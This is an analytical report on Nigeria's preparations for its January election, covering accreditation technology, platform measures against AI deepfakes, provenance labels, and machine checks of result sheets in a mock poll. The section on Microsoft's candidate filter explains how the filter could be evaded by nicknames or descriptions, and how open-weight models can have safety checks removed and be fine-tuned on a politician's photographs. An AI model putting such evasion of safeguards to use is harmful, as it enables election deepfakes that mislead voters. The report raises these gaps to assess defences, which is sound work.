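The law is the larger obstacle. City Lawyer's *BVAS and the Exclusivity of Digital Accreditation Under the Electoral Act, 2026* argues that the new Act deliberately moves away from the earlier mix of electronic accreditation and manual marking of the register. If that is right, the National Assembly would have to authorise a manual exception, which is very unlikely before 16 January.

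INEC may have more freedom to change how BVAS matches voters. Because BVAS compares each voter with only one record, the commission could accept a lower score from a voter who has already failed several times. Even if that raised the false-match rate to one in 1,000, a stranger with a stolen card would almost certainly fail, though the cardholder's sister might be more likely to pass. The Act also allows INEC to prescribe another technological device for accreditation. INEC could use a tablet with a better camera to give people whom BVAS rejects a second attempt, provided that it first tested the tablet on elderly voters.

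If it is too late for either change, INEC can still publish how many people its devices reject, which it does not appear to have done for Ekiti or Osun. Observers could do their own count in January, recording how many voters are refused at each polling unit, their approximate ages, and whether the problem was with the card, the fingerprint or the face.

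## What technology companies, parties and newsrooms were asked to do

The forum also made requests of people outside INEC, because the commission cannot take a video off TikTok or check rumours for every radio station. According to allAfrica, it urged platforms to label political content made with AI, make political advertising more transparent, improve moderation in Nigerian languages and respond quickly to deceptive impersonation. It asked parties and candidates to adopt an ethical code for AI, and newsrooms to set up forensics desks and teach the public about manipulated content. Microsoft was the only company reported to have made a specific commitment in the outcome document.

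### Microsoft and the list of candidates

Dave Leichtman, Microsoft's senior director of global elections, told the forum that the company would load INEC's final candidate list into its systems. allAfrica reported that the aim was to stop people from using Microsoft's generative AI to make "unrealistic images of candidates". He presumably meant misleading images, the term in the outcome document, since realistic fakes are more dangerous. *Microsoft, Google pledge support for election misinformation monitoring* (Taiwo-Obalonye, 2026) describes a broader restriction on generating images of anyone on the list.

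A filter of this kind can refuse any request that includes the name of a candidate on the list. If the user uploads a photograph to alter, the filter can compare the face with reference pictures. After the model generates an image, the filter can check it and withhold it if it shows a listed person.

The name check is easy to run but also easy to get round. A user can ask for "Jagaban", a traditional title by which many Nigerians know Tinubu, or describe his glasses and cap. Many candidates for state assemblies also share their names with thousands of other people. The face checks are harder to fool, but they need a reliable photograph of every candidate, and INEC's portal handled more than 15,000 nominations. Microsoft might therefore choose to protect only famous candidates, even though fact-checkers are less likely to notice a fake of a local one.

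The list also leaves out people a forger might want to imitate, such as Amupitan, who is not a candidate. A filter built only from the list would not stop a picture that appears to show him postponing the vote. Microsoft could easily add INEC's commissioners by hand. Microsoft also needs the version of the list that INEC posted on 31 October, more than two weeks after Leichtman spoke.

A larger gap is that the filter works only on requests that pass through Microsoft's systems. Other companies set their own rules, and the Brennan Center found in tests that popular chatbots were still making election deepfakes shortly before the American midterms. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run at home, no company sees the request. The user can remove the safety checks and train the model on a few photographs of a specific politician.

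An image filter doesn't stop cloned voices either. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026) lists the fake Tinubu voice notes as an AI incident, though it repeats the mistaken claim that the activist Martins Otse circulated them. The filter would also have missed the video of an armoured vehicle outside INEC's headquarters, because no candidate appeared in it. If the forger had used a Microsoft tool, the filter might have stopped the fake 2025 picture of Peter Obi having tea with Sani Abacha.

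It is unclear whether Microsoft had loaded the list by early December. A newsroom could find out in an afternoon by asking Microsoft's image generator for compromising pictures of the 18 presidential candidates and a sample of local candidates.

Leichtman linked the promise to the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in Elections, which technology companies signed in 2024. He said it requires them to remove content that uses the likeness of a candidate or election official without permission. In fact, the signatories agreed only to try to detect deceptive election content and respond appropriately, which can mean adding a label. Taiwo-Obalonye notes that the accord also expired at the end of 2024, so Nigeria is relying on Microsoft's goodwill, although Leichtman said the company still keeps to the accord.

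### Labels, signed records and hidden watermarks

A visible label is a notice on a post that its content was made or altered with AI. Platforms either ask the uploader to declare this or add the label when their software detects AI. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-made content and bans harmful or misleading examples, according to Brand Spur's *TikTok continues to strengthen safety measures in Nigeria* (2026). TikTok removed just over 93,000 videos under its AI rules in the last quarter of 2025. This figure may be for Nigeria or the whole world, and it includes only videos that TikTok caught. Self-declaration may work for campaigns that want to keep their accounts, but forgers have a strong incentive not to declare their use of AI.

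Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Under C2PA, an open standard that Adobe, Microsoft and Google support, a camera or AI program creates this record and signs it cryptographically. The signature also covers a short code computed from the picture. If somebody changes the picture, the code no longer matches, and software can report the mismatch.

Removing the whole record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and messaging apps commonly discard the record when they compress a photograph. A missing record proves little, because most genuine photographs never had one.

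Platforms may not show viewers a video's C2PA record even when it is intact. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its record in place, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The platforms may have improved since then.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Heavy editing, or redrawing the image with another model, may destroy it. A detector usually recognises only certain companies' watermarks, and people who run open-weight models can generally switch the watermark off.

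A watermark is the only one of these methods with much chance of working on a voice note that has passed through a dozen WhatsApp groups, and only if the forger used a service that adds one. C2PA seems more useful for showing that something is genuine. INEC could sign its announcements, and news agencies could sign their photographs of rallies, so that a reporter could check a disputed picture against the signed original.

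#### What labels do to belief

Even if people learn from a label that a video is fake, the harm may remain. In the experiment by Hameleers and his colleagues, a fact-check shown straight after a deepfake did not repair the politician's reputation.

*Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) tested ways to stop people sharing false posts about COVID-19, using about 15,000 Facebook users, roughly half of them Nigerian. Warning flags had no measurable effect on what participants said they would share. AI labels on political videos may work differently, but this result is a reason not to expect much from them.

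Labels can also cast doubt on real pictures. Phones routinely use AI to sharpen photographs. If a platform put the same label on a sharpened photo of a real crowd as on a picture of an invented one, opponents would have an excuse to dismiss the real crowd. Platforms would do better to state on the label what the AI changed.

### Moderation in Nigerian languages

Platforms usually use software first to score each post for likely violations. They may remove the clearest cases automatically and send doubtful ones to human reviewers. Both the software and the review depend on people who know the language well enough to prepare training examples and recognise a threat disguised as a proverb.

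Adewolu Adene, Google's head of government affairs and public policy for West Africa, admitted at the forum that the company had not solved this. Taiwo-Obalonye reports that he blamed the diversity of languages and a lack of training data, and said it "would be deceitful" to call Google's system perfected. Google is working with civic groups to improve it. Adene also said that NITDA, Nigeria's information technology agency, had recognised Google's reporting under a code of practice, but such reporting does not show how much abuse in Hausa or Igbo Google misses.

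Participants pressed the companies on content moderation. Iveli Ube, who directs a civic group, said that online abuse of women often occurs in languages other than English, and asked how moderation systems account for local expressions. Rosemary Joines, a researcher, described users who start a live broadcast in harmless language and then mislead their audience. A filter that checks only the title or the first minute would miss the misleading content.

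TikTok interrupted more than 86,000 live broadcasts in Nigeria in the last quarter of 2025, Brand Spur reports, or about 930 a day. The total covers all kinds of violations, so it gives little information about elections or about how long a misleading broadcast ran before TikTok stopped it.

Before the 2023 election, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said it had more than 15,000 reviewers working in over 70 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, according to Leadership's *Meta partners INEC, NGOs to combat 2023 elections fake news*. That is an average of about 200 reviewers per language, though Meta probably did not divide them evenly. Its fact-checking partners in Nigeria rated posts in those three languages and English, according to the news site Techeconomy, which did not list Nigerian Pidgin, a language many people use across ethnic lines.

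Nigerian regulators were still dissatisfied with the platforms in May 2026. *Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (Alor and Eweje, 2026) records complaints that platforms moderated local languages poorly and were slow and opaque. The companies could address many of these complaints by publishing how many reviewers they have for each Nigerian language and how often those reviewers make wrong decisions.

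### Responding before the fake has spread

Dubawa describes a woman who sent a disturbing video to a fact-checker she knew. The video was a deepfake and had already spread from WhatsApp to Telegram, so deleting the first copy would have achieved very little.

A platform can save time by agreeing in advance who may report an urgent fake and who will respond outside working hours. By May, NITDA had set up an election situation room and direct channels to technology companies, according to Alor and Eweje. In November, TikTok announced a Nigerian elections taskforce of cybersecurity, misinformation and integrity staff, allAfrica reported. Leichtman said Microsoft would send somebody to a local situation room if the organisers invited it. That could help trace fakes, though Microsoft does not run the apps where most of these Nigerian fakes spread.

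A government could also use a fast channel to remove an embarrassing but accurate report. NITDA is a federal agency, and the president is running for re-election. The regulators' meeting recommended that responses to disinformation follow due process and use the least restrictive means. One safeguard would be a public log of each request, who made it and what the company did. Companies could also immediately remove only clear falsehoods, such as a wrong polling date, and leave disputed recordings online with a notice while fact-checkers examine them.

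WhatsApp is harder to moderate because Meta cannot read its encrypted messages, so it cannot search private groups for copies of a fake and delete them. It can limit how many chats a user forwards a message to, which slows true and false rumours alike. It can also act on accounts that users report.

X was not among the forum's reported supporters, and *Meta, Google, Microsoft to support INEC in tackling false claims* (Suleiman, 2026) names only those three companies as pledging help in late October. Yet an X account posted the fake picture of Obi and Abacha. X relies heavily on Community Notes, which are corrections written by users that appear only after contributors who usually disagree rate them helpful. This makes partisan notes less likely, but agreement takes time, so a note may appear too late to correct a fake posted the night before an election.

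### Who paid for the advertisement

Transparency rules let the public see who is paying to influence them. On Facebook and Instagram, political advertisers must prove who they are and where they live, and their advertisements carry a "Paid for by" notice. Meta keeps the advertisements in a searchable library for seven years. This partly addresses Amupitan's concern about microtargeting, because a reporter can look up the different messages that a party pays to show different groups.

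Other protections are weaker in Nigeria. In the United States, Brazil, India, Israel, Mexico and the United Kingdom, but not in Nigeria, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* bans advertisements that discourage voting, question an election's legitimacy or claim victory too early. Meta's general rules against false information about when and how to vote still apply in Nigeria, so an advertisement with the wrong polling date should be blocked. But premature claims of victory are a serious danger there because many people already distrust election results.

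In the United States, Meta also blocks new political advertisements in the final week before an election because opponents may not have time to answer them. Campaigns and Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day* notes that older advertisements can keep running. The concern about time applies at least as well to Nigeria, where fact-checkers have to work in several languages.

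Meta (2026) requires advertisers to disclose their use of AI in some political advertisements, as part of its plans for the American midterms. In June it began adding information to advertisements it detects were made with other companies' AI tools. Detection is better than relying entirely on advertisers' honesty, but readers have to open an "About this ad" panel to see the information.

Strict rules don't work if the company doesn't enforce them. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reports that Meta's review failed to catch election disinformation in a test where researchers submitted 14 advertisements containing disinformation and one neutral one. They based the test on material that had circulated on Facebook and X earlier in the year. Fifteen advertisements are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a bad sign for Nigeria because Brazil is one of the six countries where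 Meta's rules are strictest.

TikTok avoids some of these problems by restricting political advertising. Describing its general approach for the Philippines, TikTok said it accepts no political advertisements and stops politicians and parties from earning money through their accounts. A campaign can still privately pay a popular creator to praise its candidate without the payment appearing in any advertising library. Nigeria's advertising regulator has made political advertising the focus of its election monitoring, according to Alor and Eweje, and it would do well to start with undisclosed payments to creators.

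### The companies' defence and their critics

In the companies' defence, they have worked with INEC even though no Nigerian law specifically requires them to label deepfakes. Google was also frank about its failings. Leichtman argued that people may overestimate how much deepfakes influence elections. He works for a company that sells generative AI, but independent reviews of the 2024 elections reached a similar conclusion.

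Critics can object that almost all of this is voluntary and difficult to check. The companies have announced taskforces and partnerships, but the forum asked them to show results, such as how fast they remove an impersonation in Yoruba. Meta has stricter advertising rules for other countries, so it could probably do more for Nigeria.

Microsoft, Google and TikTok supported the forum that made these requests, but participants still questioned the companies in public. However, the reported requests to platforms contain no deadlines or targets, and the one specific commitment requires little of Microsoft.

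INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft and the Nigerian organisation Rise Networks launched an AI hackathon in October (Suleiman, 2026, *INEC, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Rise Networks launch AI hackathon*). It will almost certainly come too late for the presidential election in January and is more likely to help in later elections. The final is on 16 December, exactly a month before the vote, and the winners get technical support only after that. INEC would then still have to run the pilot its own policy requires.

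### A code of conduct for parties

A party code could commit campaigns not to publish deceptive fakes, to label other synthetic material and to withdraw mistakes promptly. It should also forbid candidates from dismissing genuine recordings as AI-made, which the forum also warned about. It would work best for accounts that clearly belong to a campaign. If Tinubu's party had adopted such a code, his aide Dada Olusegun could have been asked to produce the original of the disputed Plateau rally picture.

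The code would do much less about anonymous accounts, and parties could easily have contractors do what it prohibits. In August the All Progressives Congress accused supporters of the Accord party of circulating AI-made results from the Osun governorship election, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State* (2026). The accusation came from a rival and concerned supporters, whom a party can disown. Somebody neutral would have to decide whether the results were fake, who had made them and whether the party was responsible.

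Leichtman argued that restraint serves candidates' own interests, citing American research suggesting that voters may trust candidates less when they know the candidates have shared AI-made material. This incentive depends on voters finding out, so a code and reliable labels would strengthen each other.

It is unclear whether any party had signed such a code by early December, but there was still time for a short one. Nigerian presidential candidates have signed peace accords before previous elections, and a similar document could include a few sentences about fabricated recordings. It would have no legal force, but voters could hold candidates to what they had signed.

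### Forensics desks and public education

A newsroom forensics desk has staff who know how to obtain an original file, search for earlier copies, compare a scene with the real place and interpret a detector's score. Their checks can stop a newspaper from spreading a fake further. They help less with an anonymous voice note that has no original, and few local radio stations can afford such a desk. A shared desk, perhaps run by an existing fact-checking group, would suit those stations better.

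TikTok and the Nigeria Union of Journalists have trained more than 300 journalists, according to *2027 elections* (Precious, 2026), or about eight for each state and the capital territory if spread evenly. The training should help, but trained reporters still need time and an editor willing to hold a story. Some mistakes can be avoided without forensics. TVC News could have avoided its false claim about Otse by reading the published fact-checks.

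allAfrica reported that organisations outside INEC are also building AI platforms to add up election results. Samson Itodo's warning about opaque systems applies to these platforms too. A newsroom that published a wrong total from one of them could mislead more people than many deepfakes do.

*INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that on 2 December Amupitan urged the media to amplify the truth and warned that people routinely use AI to cause confusion about voting procedures. "Routinely" goes further than the documented Nigerian cases, most of which concern politicians or could have been made without AI. Newsrooms can still follow the advice by leading with the correct polling date and keeping the rumour out of the headline.

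Dubawa is making videos for the in-app Election Centre that TikTok developed with INEC. The videos explain how misinformation spreads and how to identify manipulated content. TikTok had already launched an AI literacy hub for Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa in July (Whitehead, 2026, *TikTok Launches In-App AI Literacy Hub in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya*). These projects reach TikTok users, but not people who get their news from radio or WhatsApp. In 2023, Meta worked with local radio stations on English and Pidgin dramas about false news, an approach that would suit voters without smartphones.

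TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it's unprepared* says the research firm SB Morgen Intelligence surveyed 829 people in eight states. Most feared that AI would fuel political misinformation, yet they relied mainly on social media for political news. Since many Nigerians are already worried about AI, more warnings about its dangers might only make them distrust genuine reports as well.

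Teaching people to spot fake audio by ear is also unpromising, since brief training did not improve listeners' detection in experiments. Asking people to think about accuracy before they share has worked better. In the trial by Offer-Westort and colleagues, such prompts cut the intended sharing of false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5%. The effect is small, but prompts are cheap and can reach millions of people.

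Prebunking, which means warning people about a particular falsehood before they hear it, may suit an election better because some of the likely lies are predictable. Voters who already know where INEC would announce a postponement can reject a fake announcement even if they can't tell that the voice is cloned. INEC and radio stations could remind people where to check in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Pidgin and English every day until the vote.

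## Checking result sheets by machine and the rehearsal of 28 November

INEC wants to check each result sheet by machine before it reaches the IReV portal, so its software can affect whether the public sees a result even after officials have counted the ballots. The forum asked INEC to publish a protocol for this stage. According to allAfrica, the protocol should cover the capture of Form EC8A, any use of AI to read its figures, transmission, collation, and what officials do when figures disagree. Participants also wanted independent audits and stress tests of the upload system before the election.

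INEC does not appear to have published such a protocol by early December. On 1 December Premium Times was still asking what a presiding officer should do if the system rejects a result sheet, in a review carried by allAfrica as *Can INEC Address Gaps Exposed By Mock Election?* (2026). Outsiders have had to learn about the checks from speeches and interviews, in which INEC officials have described them a piece at a time.

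### What INEC has described

Babalola quotes Amupitan as saying on 6 October that AI auditing tools were "being integrated" into the verification of results, which suggests that the work was unfinished. Agbo reports that on 22 October Lawrence Bayode, INEC's director of ICT, described a proposed system that would compare the figures an officer types with those on the paper sheet and its scanned copy. The officer would have to resolve any difference before the system allowed the upload.

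In London on 12 November, Amupitan presented the safeguard as finished. INEC quoted him as saying that if a result is not accurate at the polling unit, "it will not go ...". On 26 November, Victoria Eta-Messi, the director of voter education, said the figures typed into the electronic form, the EEC8A, must match the number of voters accredited at the unit, allAfrica reported.

Bayode said in a television interview on 30 November that INEC had tested optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in an image, during its national rehearsal two days earlier. NigerianEye's *‘I’d be a fool to remove it’* (2026) reports that the test was meant to make sure the results on IReV matched those from the polling units.

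These accounts probably describe one upload process with at least two checks. One is an arithmetic check, in which the device compares the votes the officer typed with the number of voters it accredited, and presumably tests whether the totals add up. A spreadsheet could do this, so it needs no AI. It is also the older part of the process. In the Osun governorship election in August, officers filled in the electronic form at 87% of the polling units that Yiaga Africa sampled, according to the state-owned Voice of Nigeria (VON).

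The other check requires AI software to read the paper form. An OCR program finds the form in the photograph, straightens it and isolates each box. A neural network trained on handwritten digits then works out the most likely number in each box, usually with a confidence score. The program can compare that number with the typed figure and flag any difference.

Reading the image could also stop cheating that an arithmetic check would miss. Eta-Messi said some officials had sent pictures that were "far from being an election result". If an officer typed plausible numbers but photographed a blank wall, the numbers would pass the arithmetic check, but OCR software would find no result sheet in the picture.

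It is unclear how much of this INEC has built. Bayode also said the OCR system had been programmed to capture each picture's time and location, but those details are stored in the image file, and OCR reads only what is visible on the sheet. He or the reporter may have been using "OCR" to mean the whole upload system. Amupitan told the forum that software could flag "unusual patterns", but INEC has not said whether this is a separate tool.

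INEC also does not seem to have published a pilot report for either check, although PETAD requires a pilot in real elections, with a formal report, before a national rollout. The Osun election could count as a pilot of the electronic form, but not of the comparison with scanned sheets, which Bayode was still calling a proposal two months later. The rehearsal does not count either, because it is not a real election. Unless INEC has tried the comparison in a by-election, 16 January would be its first use in a real election.

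Amupitan said in London that INEC had considered an entirely new technology for 2027 but decided to strengthen its existing systems because there was too little time. That decision was prudent, and the same reasoning counts against relying on a machine-reading check of result sheets that INEC was still testing seven weeks before the vote.

### How many alerts would be real

INEC has not published an error rate for its checks, so the following figures are hypothetical. They show why even an accurate check can raise mostly false alerts.

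Suppose each of the 176,846 polling units produces one presidential result sheet and 0.5% of sheets, or about 884, contain a real mismatch. The software catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the rest.

| | Sheets | Stopped by the check | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mismatch | 884 | 840 | 44 |
| Sound sheet | 175,962 | 1,760 | 174,202 |
| Total | 176,846 | 2,600 | 174,246 |

Only about a third of the 2,600 alerts would be real mismatches. The software correctly clears 99% of sound sheets, but there are 199 times as many sound sheets as faulty ones, so the 1% it wrongly flags would outnumber all the faulty ones.

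The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the assumed rates of mismatches and false stops. If the software wrongly stopped only 0.1% of sound sheets, about five alerts in six would be real. The share would be about the same if 5% of all sheets contained a mismatch and the false-stop rate stayed at 1%. INEC could estimate both rates by running the software on the Osun result sheets and having people check every alert and a sample of the sheets that passed.

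A false-stop rate of 1% is harder to achieve than it sounds, because a presidential sheet has a vote figure for each of 18 candidates and one misread figure is enough to cause an alert. If the software read each figure correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would still misread at least one figure on about 1.8% of sheets. To reach 1%, it would have to read about 99.94% of figures correctly, in the handwriting of many thousands of officers.

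Each unit also produces a Senate and a House sheet on 16 January, so the same rates would give about 7,800 alerts in all. At five minutes each, 130 trained reviewers could clear them in five hours. However, reviewers who see two false alarms for every real one may get used to dismissing alerts. Officials who check duplicate voters face the opposite risk, since they may trust the software too readily because it is usually right.

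### What a blocked upload means on election night

If an officer counts 212 votes for a candidate and writes 212 on the paper but types 221, the device rejects the upload. The officer can then correct the mistake and upload the sheet a minute later, while the ballots are still on the table and the party agents are there to confirm the right number. Eta-Messi had this case in mind when she said the form helps officials to correct themselves, and it is a good reason to have the check.

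A mistake on the paper sheet is harder to correct, because the agents may already have signed it and taken their copies. If the officer changes only the original, it will no longer match the copies, and a party that finds the difference the next day will reasonably suspect fraud. The officer would have to correct every copy in front of the agents, some of whom may have gone home.

If the software misreads a correct sheet, the officer has nothing to fix, but she can take another photograph in better light. If that fails too, the quickest way to finish is to type whatever number the software seems likely to accept. The upload would then put a false figure in the electronic record, and the check would have caused the kind of mismatch it was meant to prevent. A protocol should forbid this and give the officer someone to call who can release the sheet.

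The remaining case is a unit with more votes than accredited voters, where the officer must cancel the result. Some sheets from such units reached the portal in 2023, and INEC wants the new check to keep them off it. But those sheets were also public evidence that something had gone wrong at the unit. If the software blocks them, the public will see only that a sheet is missing, which could equally be due to a failed network or a lost device.

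The forum had asked INEC not to suspend sheets automatically, and blocking an upload suspends the sheet. INEC could reply that a person at the polling unit resolves the problem, so the machine doesn't make the final decision. That is convincing for the arithmetic check, because the device almost always adds correctly and the officer can see the mistake herself. It is much less convincing for OCR, where the officer may be right but have no way to get the device to accept her reading.

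INEC could let the arithmetic check block an upload but let the reading check only flag one, so that a flagged sheet would still appear on IReV at once. For sheets with too many votes, the portal could show the photograph with a notice that the officer has cancelled the result.

A false stop probably would not lose anyone's vote, since the officer still carries the signed form to the collation centre. But the legal fallback to paper is for a "communication failure", and software refusing a sheet over a working network may not count as one. In the illustration, the 1,760 sound sheets that the software stopped would come from units with about a million registered voters. If those sheets came mostly from poorly lit places, whole districts could be missing from the portal on election night, and the parties would react before they had a technical explanation.

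Leadership reports that a Yiaga Africa policy brief asked INEC to state which result should prevail. The question is more pressing when a unit's result has three versions: the signed paper, the typed form and the software's reading. The signed paper seems the natural choice because agents saw the officer fill it in.

#### What the check cannot catch

Software that checks the figures on a result sheet against each other will accept a false result if its figures agree. The ADC, Atiku's party, gave an example after the rehearsal, allAfrica reported. If somebody changed a unit's figures from 113 accredited voters and 108 ballots to 740 and 735, the difference would still be five, and the sheet would pass with 627 invented votes. The party stressed that it was not alleging this had happened.

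The example is sound but makes the fraud look easier than it is. The accreditation figure comes from the BVAS device, so nobody can change it by hand. A cheat would need to accredit 627 people who were not there or alter the record inside INEC's systems. The ADC is worried about the second possibility, and a check that INEC runs on its own servers does little to address that worry.

INEC could address this by publishing the number of accredited voters from each polling unit as soon as voting ends, before anyone knows how many votes a cheat would need. Leadership reported that Samson Itodo, Yiaga Africa's director, has asked INEC to keep its promise to upload accreditation figures alongside Form EC8A. Party agents could note the number shown on the device and compare it with the portal.

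### Albania's pilot

Albania's electoral commission has tried AI even closer to the count. In partial mayoral elections in 2025, it tested software that recognised the votes on ballot papers as staff held them up to be scanned. International IDEA's *From pilot to policy* reports that the commission used the tool in only 3% of polling locations and continued the manual count alongside it.

The software was accurate at first, but as the night went on, tired staff held up the ballots too briefly, and the system tended to count some twice. It also missed valid ballots with slight irregularities, and missed more as handling made the marks fainter. The manual count protected the result, and the commission learned about two faults it had not foreseen.

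INEC's plan is safer than Albania's in one respect, because people count the votes and fill in the sheet before any software reads it. A misreading can delay a result or corrupt the typed copy, but it should not change the signed one. The plan is also riskier, because a check built into every BVAS upload would run in all 176,846 polling units at once, while Albania could watch its software closely at a few locations.

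The Albanian faults also appeared only late in the evening, under conditions that a short daytime test would not reproduce. INEC's rehearsal was due to end at 2.30 pm, but on election day Nigerian officers will photograph their sheets after a full day's work, many of them by torchlight or phone light.

### The rehearsal

On 28 November INEC ran a mock election at 17,676 polling units, about a tenth of the total. Voters brought their cards, went through a BVAS check, and marked dummy ballots listing invented parties such as AQUA, BLUE and GOLD. Officers then counted the ballots and sent result sheets to IReV.

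Yiaga Africa deployed 347 observers and 60 data clerks, according to Eboesomi (2026). The observers covered 300 polling units. Premium Times reported that only 36% of units had started by 9.30, an hour after the planned opening, and 65% by 10 o'clock. In Osun in August, 94.5% of units were open by 8.30, according to INEC's figures in VON (2026). Staff may take a rehearsal less seriously than an election, but the gap is large and supports the view that a single state election is a poor guide to a national one.

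Yiaga Africa's observers also reported BVAS malfunctions and trouble uploading result sheets. Some presiding officers used their own phones as hotspots. INEC can't rely on its temporary staff's mobile data to run an election, and a private connection may raise security concerns unless the device encrypts what it sends.

#### INEC's assessment

Amupitan watched the exercise in Jos, in Plateau State, and called it impressive. He said that many voters had passed the fingerprint check and that those who failed "were able to do facial accreditation", according to Premium Times' *Mock Accreditation* (2026). As proof that the system worked for all ages, he cited an elderly woman who had voted successfully. After the failures in Ekiti, one success in front of the chairman is weak evidence. A count of elderly voters whom the devices rejected across all the units would be much better.

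Reporters in many states broadly agreed that the machines had worked. The Sun's *INEC’s mock poll reveals strength, gaps* (2026) found that BVAS and IReV largely performed well, but that turnout was poor and officials or materials arrived late in several places. In Kaduna, officials were absent for hours. In Kano, INEC had to replace a device that kept showing a wrong-password error.

Low turnout makes the favourable technical reports less informative. At one unit in Kano, none of the 2,148 registered voters had voted by 10 o'clock, and at another only eight of 736 had. Recognising eight people hardly tests a device, and a sheet with eight votes is much easier to add up, type and read by machine than one with 400. Amupitan suggested that the monthly sanitation exercise, a morning when residents stay at home to clean, had kept people away. Some residents of Jos blamed poor publicity instead,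 according to allAfrica.

The parties had a similar complaint. Yusuf Dantalle, who chairs the Inter-Party Advisory Council, which represents Nigeria's registered parties, said INEC had held the exercise without properly involving the parties or informing voters (Suleiman, 2026, *IPAC accuses INEC of sidelining parties during mock election*). When the device blocks a sheet, party agents would have to agree to a correction. If few of them took part in the exercise, INEC missed a chance to practise the hardest part of the procedure.

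#### How many sheets arrived

INEC does not seem to have published an upload rate. The nearest figure comes from the ADC, which had examined 37,712 result sheets on the portal by 11 a.m. the next day. That is more than two for each polling unit, so the rehearsal apparently included several contests. If there were three, as there will be on 16 January, a complete upload would have been 53,028 sheets, and the ADC examined 71% of them. The true rate could be higher if the party did not examine every sheet, or if there were fewer contests and some officers sent extra pictures.

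For comparison, INEC had uploaded results from 2,862 of Osun's 3,763 polling units, or 76%, when Peoples Gazette checked on election day (*OsunDecides*, 2026), and more were still arriving. Yiaga Africa's observers found that officers had scanned and sent the result sheet at 85% of the units they sampled. Uploading does not seem to have collapsed as it did in 2023, but by either figure the public could not look up results from hundreds of units that night.

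The rehearsal should have shown whether IReV could accept a presidential sheet, provided that INEC set up the mock contest in the same way as the real one. It was a weaker test of capacity because a tenth of the polling units produces roughly a tenth of the traffic, though Eta-Messi had said it would show whether the system could handle data on a national scale. Three sheets from every unit on 16 January would make about 530,000, 14 times as many as the ADC counted. Engineers can simulate the rest of the traffic by having computers send dummy images, the usual way to run a stress test, but INEC has apparently not said whether it did so.

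The exercise also appears not to have included collation, since the published plan ended with the transmission of results. Amupitan has called the collation centres the core of the problem. A rehearsal that continued to the ward and local government levels would have shown how collation officers deal with a sheet missing from the portal.

#### Polling units that do not match

The most specific finding came from Yiaga Africa, which compared INEC's list of polling units with the list set up on IReV and found discrepancies in 47 wards and 453 polling units. The total number of wards is also uncertain. allAfrica reported that the exercise covered 8,838, but President Tinubu's campaign said there are 8,809.

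The 453 units are only about 0.3% of the total, but at average size they would have some 256,000 registered voters between them. The mismatch matters because each sheet has to be filed under the right unit on the portal, and INEC attributes the failure of 2023 to exactly this kind of gap in the set-up. Officials might be unable to upload the result from a unit that is missing from IReV, and someone could conveniently file an invented result under a unit that exists only there.

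This is an ordinary database problem, and INEC can fix it before January. Premium Times reported that the ADC gave INEC 14 days from 29 November to publish a corrected list and allow independent checks. The deadline is partly meant for partisan show, but the demand is reasonable, and publishing a list costs almost nothing.

#### The missing metadata

The ADC also complained that none of the 37,712 pictures carried visible metadata, the information in an image file about when and where the picture was taken and on what device. The party conceded that this did not prove anyone had altered the pictures. It asked INEC to show that the originals existed and to let parties and auditors examine them.

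Bayode replied that INEC had kept the metadata on its own systems and would make it public for the general election. He said he would be "a fool" to remove it, because he too needs to know where results come from. The metadata was visible in 2023 and helped outsiders notice that some officials had uploaded results from private homes. Officials may do this for innocent reasons, such as looking for a signal, but people can still use the location to decide which sheets to ask about.

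His answer is plausible, and the ADC has no evidence against it. But it means INEC will switch on a public feature for the first time on election day. The commission could remove the doubt by adding the metadata to the rehearsal sheets now. It would be better still if each BVAS device signed its photographs cryptographically, because ordinary metadata is easy to edit.

### The results that NEIS published

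The day after the rehearsal, INEC disowned a website that claimed to have its results. *Obi 5.77m, Tinubu 5.61m, Atiku 5.47m* (Nwafor, 2026) reports that the Nigeria Election Intelligence System (NEIS) gave Peter Obi 5,775,102 votes, Bola Tinubu 5,612,075 and Atiku Abubakar 5,471,831.

The figures could not have been real, because none of the three men or their parties was on the dummy ballots. NEIS also claimed a total of more than 17 million votes, but 17,676 polling units of average size have only about ten million registered voters, and hardly anybody turned up at many of the units.

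INEC called the figures false and misleading, asked people not to share them and said it might take action against those responsible, allAfrica reported. Dele Alake, Tinubu's campaign spokesman, called NEIS a pro-Obi organisation but gave no evidence, and Premium Times could not immediately get a response from Obi's party. Alake also said that NEIS reportedly described its process as a simulation on its own website, according to allAfrica. If so, some people who shared the figures may have presented a badly labelled simulation as a real result. *2027 MOCK ELECTION* (2026), a press release on the State House website, says that NEIS claimed to be working with INEC, which would be harder to excuse than poor labelling.

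There is no evidence that AI was involved in producing the NEIS figures. A simulation could use AI, but the three seven-digit numbers could also have come from a spreadsheet or been made up. Like the false timetables earlier in the year, the figures needed only a website and a plausible name. Alake also accused the opposition of spreading AI-generated images, but that was a separate complaint.

INEC's denial was quick and easy to believe because anyone who had seen a ballot paper knew that Obi was not on it. On the night of 16 January, a site that publishes early totals will be listing real candidates, and its figures may be wrong by only a few per cent. INEC will have no official total to compare them with until collation ends, perhaps a day or more later. Until then, the best rebuttal will be the result sheets on IReV, which newsrooms and observers can add up themselves. Each valid sheet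 that the software holds back will make it harder for them to disprove an invented figure.
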